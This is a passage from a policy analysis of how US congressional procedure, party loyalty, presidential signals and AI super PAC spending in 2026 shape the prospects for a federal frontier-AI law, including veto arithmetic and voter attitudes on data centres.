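The parties come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In the defence bill for fiscal 2025, which passed with votes from both parties, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A month earlier, in November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should control that decision. No prominent figure in either party argues for letting a machine make it.

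Both parties support keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but in public that rule now rests on one sentence of policy from Congress, with no penalty or ban on spending. Biden's 2024 framework went further and forbade agencies to remove the human from steps critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which apparently includes that framework, and the public text of Trump's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The classified annex may well restore the prohibition, and nothing suggests that Trump wants to let a model launch missiles.

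Even a firm rule that a person must order any nuclear launch would not settle what AI may do beforehand. A model could sort satellite images or estimate whether an attack is real, and a president with a few minutes to decide might rely on it almost completely. A person would still give the order, as both parties say they want.

Outside nuclear command, the two parties agree on principles that commit them to very little. Trump's memorandum and Biden's both called for reliable systems, accountable commanders, respect for civil liberties and quick military adoption of frontier models. The dispute over whether a supplier may add its own limits is partly within the Republican Party, with National Review and the White House on opposite sides. Surveillance divides both parties, as the vote on Davidson's bill showed. In each, defenders of the intelligence agencies fear losing useful data, while civil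 libertarians want the agencies to get a court order first.

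## How do the procedures of Congress and divisions in the executive hinder agreement?

Most members of both parties could support a bill on frontier AI and still never get to vote on it. Committee chairs choose which bills to take up, the Speaker largely controls which of those reach the House floor, and 41 senators can keep most bills from a final vote. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan faced the first two obstacles in 2026 with the Great American AI Act, the long draft that their FRONTIER Act came from.

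### The Great American AI Act in committee

The Speaker of the House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over its subjects, and any of those committees can hold it up unless the Speaker sets a deadline. The 269-page draft covered federal research, cyber security, school lessons, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

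Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills, each meant for one committee. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. How many bills that was is unclear, because Saxena writes that the committee approved all 11 but also that each went to the committee responsible for its subject. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. None of the bills approved in July had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

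Splitting the draft allowed the easier parts to advance but separated them from the safety rules. In a single bill, a member who wanted research money for a local university would have had a reason to accept the audits too. After the split, that member could vote for the money and ignore the audits. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a floor vote in December, after an Energy and Commerce hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Even on that schedule, the committee would have had only a few weeks to examine a bill that licenses verifiers and lets the commerce secretary suspend a model.

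On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, and that Obernolte saw significant progress in the talks. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, even if a committee has approved it. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and persuade new chairs to take it up.

Zoe Lofgren of California, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, names AI among her priorities for legislation in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, but she expects politics to make it harder than her other two, quantum technology and fusion. Frank Pallone of New Jersey will probably take over Energy and Commerce. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) cites an analysis that found at least eight Republicans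 and four Democrats are leaving that committee. It claims the broadest jurisdiction of any committee that writes policy, so it has to divide its time between the FRONTIER Act, health care, broadband and drinking water.

A committee's approval does not guarantee a floor vote either. In September, 107 House Democrats sent Speaker Mike Johnson a letter asking him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, wanted the House to pass Obernolte's legislation even though Obernolte is a Republican. But the letter does not bind the Speaker. Members can force a bill to the floor with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, more than twice as many as the letter had.

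The minority also has little power to investigate. Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026) reports that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath but needed Johnson to arrange it. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that a chair controls the committee's agenda, decides which bills get a vote, and usually controls subpoenas. Democrats will gain these powers in January, and Republicans with their own AI bills will then depend on Democratic chairs.

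### How many Republicans will Democrats need?

As of 1 December, Lau and colleagues gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and Republicans 173, with three seats not counted. They put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, a Democratic gain of nine seats from the outgoing Senate, which has 53 Republicans. The Democratic totals were lower on election night, when the Associated Press estimated about 255 House seats and Democrats had at least 54 Senate seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*).

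The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so the votes of 11 Republican senators would not be enough without two thirds of the House. If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans. If those seats were vacant at the time of the vote, they would need 29 to reach 288, which is two thirds of the 432 members voting.

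In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel explained why large majorities often change so little. If all 100 senators stood in a line, from the one who wants the strictest federal AI law to the one who wants the loosest, supporters of a stricter law would have to win over the 60th senator to end debate and the 67th to override a veto. With 56 Democrats, all standing ahead of every Republican, these would be the fourth and eleventh Republicans. Krehbiel calls the members whose consent decides the outcome "pivotal".

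A hypothetical scale illustrates how much these obstacles can limit a law. A score of 0 means no federal duties on developers, and 10 means developers need a licence before every release. Suppose that current policy is at 2 and that each policymaker prefers whichever option is closer to their own position.

- The 60th senator wants 5, and will therefore accept anything between 2 and 8.
- The 67th senator wants 3, and will accept nothing above 4.
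- The president wants 1, so he will veto any increase at all.

Supporters of a stricter law then have to override the president, and the strictest law they can pass is 4, even if most senators want 8. If the 67th senator wanted 2 or less, no stricter law could pass. But if an accident moves that senator from 3 to 4, the limit rises to 6, because 6 is as far above 4 as current policy, at 2, is below it. A small change in that senator's position can therefore allow a larger change in the law.

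The 60-vote threshold in the Senate also protects existing rules. A Republican who wants to replace state laws with weak federal duties needs 60 votes, and if senators are ordered from most conservative to most liberal, the 60th is a Democrat. Each party can therefore block what the other wants most, and policy stays where it is unless someone finds a proposal that the pivotal members of both parties prefer to current policy.

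If Trump signed a bill, it would need the votes of four Republican senators and no Republican representatives, rather than the 11 senators and 31 representatives needed to override his veto. Democrats could abolish the filibuster, which lets 41 senators prolong debate, by majority vote, but this would help much less because Trump could still veto the bill. Budget bills can already pass the Senate by simple majority through reconciliation, which Republicans used in 2025 when they attached the moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would rule out most safety duties.

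Krehbiel's basic model places policy on a single scale, but negotiators on the FRONTIER Act disagree about both how strict the duties should be and what happens to state laws. They could trade concessions on one issue for concessions on the other, so the model may underestimate the chance of agreement. It may also overestimate that chance in other ways, because it assumes that a chair lets the bill out of committee and that every Democrat prefers a modest law to none.

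The 60-vote rule can stop a bill in the Senate even when the House passes it almost unanimously. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill on who should pay for the power lines that data centres need. Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57–43 vote, three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

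The second bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, passed. It speeds up federal approval of projects including data centres and power plants. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) reported that two senators from each party wrote the bill and that the Senate passed it 62–33 on 20 November, with 14 Democrats and one independent in favour. The House sent it to Trump eleven days later, with 46 Democrats voting for it, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Congress can therefore move quickly on a contested subject, even after an election, once a bill has a text that enough of the other party will accept.

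### The defence bill as a vehicle

Congressional leaders often avoid a separate vote on a measure by adding it to a must-pass bill, usually the annual defence bill (the NDAA). Few members want to vote against that bill, and a single vote covers hundreds of provisions, which saves floor time. The president cannot reject one provision without vetoing the whole bill.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group that Congress set up in 2018, got its leading recommendations into law through the defence bill, according to Federal News Network. One of them created the post of national cyber director, who advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across the government.

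Attaching a measure to the must-pass defence bill spares it a separate floor vote, but it can still fail late in the process, often without a public explanation. After each chamber passes its own defence bill, the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees negotiate a common text, in recent years mostly in private. If a provision falls outside their jurisdiction, they normally want the consent of the leaders of the committee responsible for it. The chip bills therefore needed Tim Scott's approval. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader can also keep a provision out, and the White House can threaten a veto.

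Once the negotiators finish, both chambers usually vote on the whole text without amendments. Members may have only a few days to read it, and a member who dislikes one AI provision has to decide whether to oppose the entire defence bill because of it. In Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, a critic complained that the December 2024 bill had passed swiftly with "troubling provisions" to speed up military use of AI. Part of this complaint is about the policy itself, which the critic would probably have opposed however many hearings Congress had held.

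Democrats made a stronger case about procedure over the permitting bill, which leaders rushed to the House floor as a standalone measure. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, objected that the House had not held the usual hearings or markups, the meetings at which a committee amends a bill. *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026) reports that he called the approach "take it or leave it". The Rules Committee voted down every amendment Democrats offered.

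The lack of scrutiny would matter a great deal for the FRONTIER Act because the bill leaves some key terms undefined. Members could catch these gaps in a markup. If leaders add the bill to a must-pass package before a markup, companies and courts may have to work out what the terms mean. The chip bills carried less of this risk because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already debated and amended versions of them.

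### Should AI have a committee of its own?

In November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI, which Congress would create for that particular purpose, usually for a limited time. He wrote to both candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, and withheld his endorsement while he waited for a plan. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Van Hollen favoured a joint committee, with members from both chambers.

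Schumer, who beat Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a select panel. His spokeswoman had earlier said he was working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics". Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would lose work to the new panel, said the plan "makes no sense".

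The main argument for a new committee is that no existing one can negotiate the whole bargain. Energy and Commerce can discuss audits and Foreign Affairs can discuss chip exports, but neither can discuss both. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Congress should form a joint committee because automated AI research, in which AI systems help build better ones, is too urgent for the usual process.

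During the Nvidia investigation, House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of the interviews with Jensen Huang and the company's general counsel on 1 and 2 December. Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said its regular briefings left it "uniquely positioned" to ask how chips had reached China (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). He blamed the committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, for the exclusion. A joint panel might have brought together the people with the intelligence and the people with the export records, though its leaders could also have excluded someone.

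The chairs' objections are partly self-interested but also practical. A new committee would have to hire staff and learn the subject, while the Commerce and Science committees already have drafts. It would also give lobbyists a single small group to persuade. A select committee can hold hearings and publish reports, but it cannot send a bill to the floor unless the resolution creating it says otherwise.

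Earlier select committees had very different powers and results.

| Committee | Power over bills | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on Homeland Security, 2002 | Could combine the proposals of the standing committees into one bill | The House passed the bill about five weeks after creating the committee; it became law that November |
| Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, 2011 | Could send both chambers a bill that they could not amend or filibuster | The six Democrats and six Republicans failed to agree on one |
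| House select committee on China, since 2023 | None | Its leaders wrote the 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban; Energy and Commerce approved it 50–0 |

The 2011 committee had the strongest powers and achieved the least, because its members disagreed about taxes and spending and no procedure could change that. The 2002 committee's members were unusually united after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so its speed may not be repeatable. The China committee shows that a panel without power over bills can still produce a law if a standing committee cooperates. The China committee already works on AI. Those present at its June 2025 hearing included Moran, who later wrote the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu, and Khanna, who co-sponsors the bill to ban superintelligence (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

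Congress has also tried looser groups. In the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, the four senators asked the existing committees to avoid "tech silos". The House's bipartisan task force, chaired by Obernolte, included sector-by-sector regulation and an "incremental approach" among its principles, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). Both groups therefore left the division of subjects among committees unchanged. The task force also said little about catastrophic risk, which now worries many members. Its 273-page report used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy.

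In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after an AI incident. A caucus has no power over legislation, but it also takes none from committee chairs, which may be why it was much easier to create than a committee. If Congress wants something stronger, the best compromise is probably the 2002 model, in which the existing committees would write their own parts and a select committee would have the power to combine them.

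### Divisions among the president's officials

Members of Congress also have to work out what the administration wants, and in spring 2026 its officials disagreed among themselves. On 15 May, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that this disagreement and the time spent on Trump's summit in China were delaying a federal response to the new models. Trump signed his order on testing 18 days later.

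During the delay, House members of both parties pressed the White House to act. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led 32 of them in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They wanted more defenders to have access to models such as Mythos, and asked whether the government could help software companies check and repair the flaws that these models find. Officials within the administration were still arguing over the response, even though the members had agreed on a fairly specific request.

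The work is divided among several departments, each of which answers to different committees.

| Office | Part in frontier AI policy | Main committees that oversee it |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce: NIST and CAISI | Standards and voluntary, unclassified tests | House Science; Senate Commerce |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Licences for chip exports | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking |
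| Defense | Buying models; rules on autonomous weapons | Both Armed Services committees |
| National Security Agency | Classified tests of hacking ability | Intelligence and Armed Services in both chambers |
| Energy | Expertise in nuclear and radiological threats | House Science and House Energy and Commerce; Senate Energy |
| Treasury | A joint lead on the June order | House Financial Services; Senate Finance and Senate Banking |
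| Homeland Security: cyber agency | A joint lead on the June order; defence of civilian networks | Homeland Security in both chambers |

There are good reasons for dividing some AI work among agencies. The NSA can test a model against secret methods of attack that NIST's staff are not allowed to see, and the Energy Department runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. A single AI agency would have to copy or borrow this expertise.

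But the division makes it harder to write a law. A member who chooses one of the rival testing bills also chooses which officials gain power and which committees oversee them. Obernolte and Trahan tried to share the work among agencies in their June draft. FedScoop reported that Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation would have run a shared programme for evaluating AI systems, while Energy and NIST would have jointly led work on international standards. Sharing the work avoids a fight over which department is in charge but brings in more committees, which is partly why the draft involved eight.

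Officials' actual influence may not match their formal duties. In May the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on television that the United States and China would set up some sort of protocol on AI safety. His department later contributed to the Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres, although it is not responsible for export controls. A committee chair who reaches an understanding with the commerce secretary therefore cannot be sure that the Treasury, or the president, will accept it.

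The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic was also inconsistent. It was removing Claude while the NSA, which is part of the department, was reportedly adopting Mythos. Legislators could have found evidence both that the administration considered the company a danger and that it did not. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force may reduce such contradictions, but he created it by announcement, so it has only as much authority as he gives it.

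### CAISI's legal basis and budget

CAISI has no statute of its own, so its name, staff and priorities depend on the commerce secretary. A statute could fix its main duties and require Congress's consent to abolish it.

The House draft would authorise $100 million a year, which only permits Congress to spend up to that amount. The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money in a separate bill each year, and they often provide less. For fiscal 2024, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million. If an expert costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office space (an invented but plausible figure), $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. With $100 million, the centre could employ 200 people and have $50 million left for computing and equipment.

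More money would not give CAISI's staff stable leadership. Dean Ball describes a new head who lost the job within days, which suggests that CAISI's difficulties come partly from senior officials. Congress cannot make a secretary keep a particular expert. Developers may also hesitate to share sensitive details with an office whose leaders and purpose could change within months.

Congress could probably authorise CAISI more easily than it could pass the audits, since both parties have supported the centre. Passing the authorisation alone would cost the sponsors something that might have attracted votes for the rest, but if they hold it back for a larger package, CAISI may go another year without a legal basis.

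Even after Congress appropriates money, the administration may not spend it. Lofgren accuses the administration of "withholding money that Congress instructed them to spend" on science, and she wants future laws to be more prescriptive about how agencies use their funds. Trump would have to sign those laws, or Democrats would have to find the 11 senators and roughly 30 representatives they need to override his veto.

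## How do party loyalty, the president's positions and campaign money hinder agreement?

To override a veto, Democrats will need 11 Republican senators to vote against their own president. Whether that many will do so depends partly on what is in the bill and partly on whether Republicans have come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Many people have no firm view on a policy until they learn who supports it. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked university students to judge a generous welfare programme and a strict one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party in Congress supported a programme, they tended to follow their own party regardless of the programme's contents, and they denied that the label had influenced them.

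Presidents send the most visible signals. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they had heard he favoured. Among senators, too, Frances Lee found in *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008) that an issue split the parties more sharply when it was on the president's agenda, even if it had no obvious liberal or conservative side. Her study covered votes from 1981 to 2004.

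Dislike of the other party also hinders agreement. In *Affect, Not Ideology* (2012), Shanto Iyengar, Gaurav Sood and Yphtach Lelkes showed that partisans' hostility to each other had grown since the 1980s and was only loosely connected to their policy views. A measure can therefore lose support in one party because the other party's administration adopted it.

Even the name of an issue can signal a party allegiance. Jonathan Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011) that 60 percent of Republicans accepted that the phenomenon was real when it was called "climate change", but only 44 percent did when it was called "global warming". The wording made almost no difference to Democrats.

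John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found that people who had read a good description of a policy relied on it at least as much as on party labels. Labels should therefore matter most on subjects voters know little about, such as frontier model testing, and least on things they can see for themselves, such as a nearby data centre.

### Did "AI safety" lose Republican support?

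Republican leaders turned against President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In their July 2024 party platform, they promised to repeal it and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "Safety" from the name of the federal AI Safety Institute.

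Republican support for the work itself held up better. Thune and Klobuchar introduced the first version of their AI safety bill on 15 November 2023, 16 days after Biden signed his order, according to WLRN. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill, with two lead sponsors from each party, to authorise the AI Safety Institute. That September, well before Lutnick renamed the institute, the House Science Committee approved a similar bill by Obernolte that would have called it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Neither bill became law.

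Public opinion is harder to interpret. Republican support among local officials rose before Biden's order, so the rise cannot show the order's effect. In the spring of 2025, nearly four in five Republicans told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. That is high support for a supposedly discredited idea, but the question combined "safety" and "security", so the result doesn't separate support for one from support for the other. A proper test would present the same measure to similar groups of Republicans, labeled "safety" for one group and "security" for the other.

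The new vocabulary probably helped CAISI survive the change of president. There is less evidence that the word "security" won over anyone who had opposed the work. Congress still hasn't authorised the office, and the administration began to seek early access to models only after Mythos appeared. American party politics may not fully explain the change of name, because Britain's Labour government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

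By late 2026 some Republicans were comfortable with either "safety" or "security". Nathaniel Moran co-chairs the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary for AI security. Biden's order seems to have damaged the "safety" label for a year or two, but to have done much less damage to support for testing models for dangerous abilities.

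### The president, the Speaker and other Republicans

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later, in a series of posts on his platform Truth Social, Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

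A rule that slows every developer equally need not bankrupt any of them, so the assumption behind Trump's question, that strong rules would ruin the companies, is doubtful. Critics of the leading laboratories usually suspect that the rules would instead mainly hurt smaller rivals.

The posts also gave Republicans a less clear signal than their tone suggests, because Trump had signed the order on early access in June and signed the accord on outside audits 15 days after the posts. Republicans can therefore cite the accord to support audits or the posts to oppose a legal mandate. Musk, who disagreed with Trump about the pace of development, was also one of the Republican Party's most important donors. He put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

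House Speaker Mike Johnson, more cautious than hostile, told NBC on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one working week left before the midterm elections, so his caution meant that members would not vote on the main bills until afterwards.

Other Republicans have proposed narrow AI bills. Mike Lawler of New York announced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, four days before Johnson spoke. Their bill would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. A Republican can support these measures without contradicting Trump, while Hawley's mandatory testing bill is much harder to reconcile with the president's posts.

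Republicans in the states moved further from Trump on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Abbott and the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, both changed their positions as opposition grew. Both lost in November. Other Republicans may conclude that they should break with Trump earlier, or that doing so gains them nothing.

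### Democrats between regulation and a halt

Democrats broadly agree that Congress should regulate frontier AI, but they are divided over whether companies should keep building more capable models in the meantime. Crowell & Moring describe a framework by Maria Cantwell that would have developers promptly report failed safeguards, dangerous hacking abilities and any loss of control over an agent. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and enters the House in January, proposes independently verified safety standards, whistleblower protection and fines. These proposals, like Lieu's kill switch and Warner's testing bill, would let development continue under supervision.

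Sanders and Casar want to stop it, at least for a time, and they will gain allies in the new Congress. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. Representative-elect William Lawrence, also of Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Khanna's planned bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

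Some Democrats worry more about the downsides of rules. Jimmy Panetta of California said after the election that federal legislation should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

Schumer and Jeffries therefore have trouble making Republicans an offer. Members who promised a halt may reject a modest audit law as too weak, and the leaders would need one more Republican senator for each Democrat they lost. Adding a pause would drive away members like Panetta and almost every Republican. Still, the two wings share some proposals. El-Sayed's framework includes mandatory breach reporting, which Cantwell also wants. Khanna's prohibition would end once Congress put its safeguards in place.

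### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some non-profit groups can pass money to super PACs without naming their own donors.

Two networks fought over AI in 2026, and both set up separate committees for Democrats and Republicans. One of them, Leading the Future, wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the FEC, lists $50.3 million in receipts for August to December 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and almost all the rest from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave another $25 million in February,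 according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a compilation of FEC records.

Public First supports stricter rules. Its known donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and other Anthropic employees. By the end of September its two party committees had raised $29.2 million, about 80 percent of it from Public First Action, a non-profit that does not have to identify its donors. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to that group, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company has barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. If this condition covers the whole gift, most of the election money came from undisclosed donors.

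In May the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that two committees in the AI industry's super PAC network had used shell companies to conceal whom they were paying (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

The table compares what the networks spent on advertising and other direct efforts for or against candidates. The Public First figures combine data from two Transformer tracker pages based on FEC data, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The election results come from NDTV Profit.

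| | Leading the Future, to 22 November | Public First, to 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.3 million | $17.9 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $1.4 million |
| Total | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

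NDTV Profit gives larger spending totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, the latter by the group's own account. These totals may include staff, grants to other groups and advertising about AI that does not name a candidate. The networks' fundraising claims need similar care. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, about two and a half times what its main committee declared to the FEC for that period.

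The networks spent over a third of the money in the table on one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost that primary in June after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him.

The contest did not follow party lines. In Florida's 25th district, Public First's Republican committee supported Scott Singer, and the industry's Democratic committee had helped Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer in November. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants tighter rules, spent over $1 million against Democrat Jimmy Gomez of California and a similar sum against Republican Aaron Flint of Montana. Both candidates lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

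The donors' other gifts were much less balanced. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen Horowitz's two founders contributed $116 million in total and the Brockmans $50 million, both mostly for Republicans. Those gifts probably do more than the super PACs to make AI a partisan issue, because they let Democrats present the industry as part of Trump's coalition.

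### Why win rates do not show influence

Leading the Future's candidates won far more often than Public First's, largely because Leading the Future chose many who were likely to win anyway. Suppose, for example, that a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 40 percent chance. On average, about 41 of the 48 will win, even if the group's advertisements never change a vote.

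The spending record suggests something similar. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes two Republican primaries in one state where the industry network spent about $1.3 million on candidates who won without a run-off. Sledge calculated five days before the midterms that only 5 percent of direct AI spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future did take a large risk late in the campaign, eventually spending $5.2 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

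Counting dollars instead of candidates can also change super PACs' apparent success rate. White's *Election results*, an election-night tally of AI and cryptocurrency money, shows that super PACs achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91 percent), but that only 72 percent of the money was on the winning side.

Candidates who win with a donor's help may not do what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, has called for "federal guardrails".

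Campaign money can also influence legislators who never receive any. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the industry network meant to "intimidate" legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might well decide not to write a similar law, and that decision would not show up in any election result. But the attack on Bores also hurt the network's fundraising. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

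Campaign money helps donors most clearly by giving them access to people who can block a bill, which takes far fewer people than passing one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, hinted at this after the election when he said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Nvidia's 2025 campaign against the GAIN AI Act is better evidence of influence than any win rate, because negotiators dropped the measure after the Senate had passed it.

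### What were voters worried about?

Exit polls strongly suggest that AI was unpopular. In the NBC News poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Crowell & Moring report what appears to be the same result, but describe it as covering both AI and data centres. If the question named both, voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about cyberattacks would have given the same answer. NBC also found that 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community, and about two thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

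CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) drew on interviews with thousands of voters, at polling places and in the weeks before the elections. Most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted for Republican candidates. The television networks have shared one exit poll in past elections, so the CBS and NBC results may not be independent.

TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports on an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. It found that 65 percent opposed having one nearby, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans. Trump had strongly supported data centres, so his own voters were not simply following his lead on something they could see for themselves.

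| Reason respondents gave | Share |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Noise and other effects on daily life | 15% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

None of these is a national security concern. Voters may still care about security, since few people would think to mention China's military when explaining why they oppose a noisy data centre nearby. But the result means legislators can respond to much of this anger without addressing frontier models. For example, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, as introduced in September, would have federal energy regulators protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring.

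Democrats may now have an advantage that neither party had in the spring. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that they led by 21 points on data centres among voters in contested races. An advocacy group, Climate Power, commissioned the poll, so the size of the lead is uncertain. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 percent to 25. The link between opposing data centres and preferring Democrats remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but the survey cannot show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

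### Will 2027 bring a fight or a bargain?

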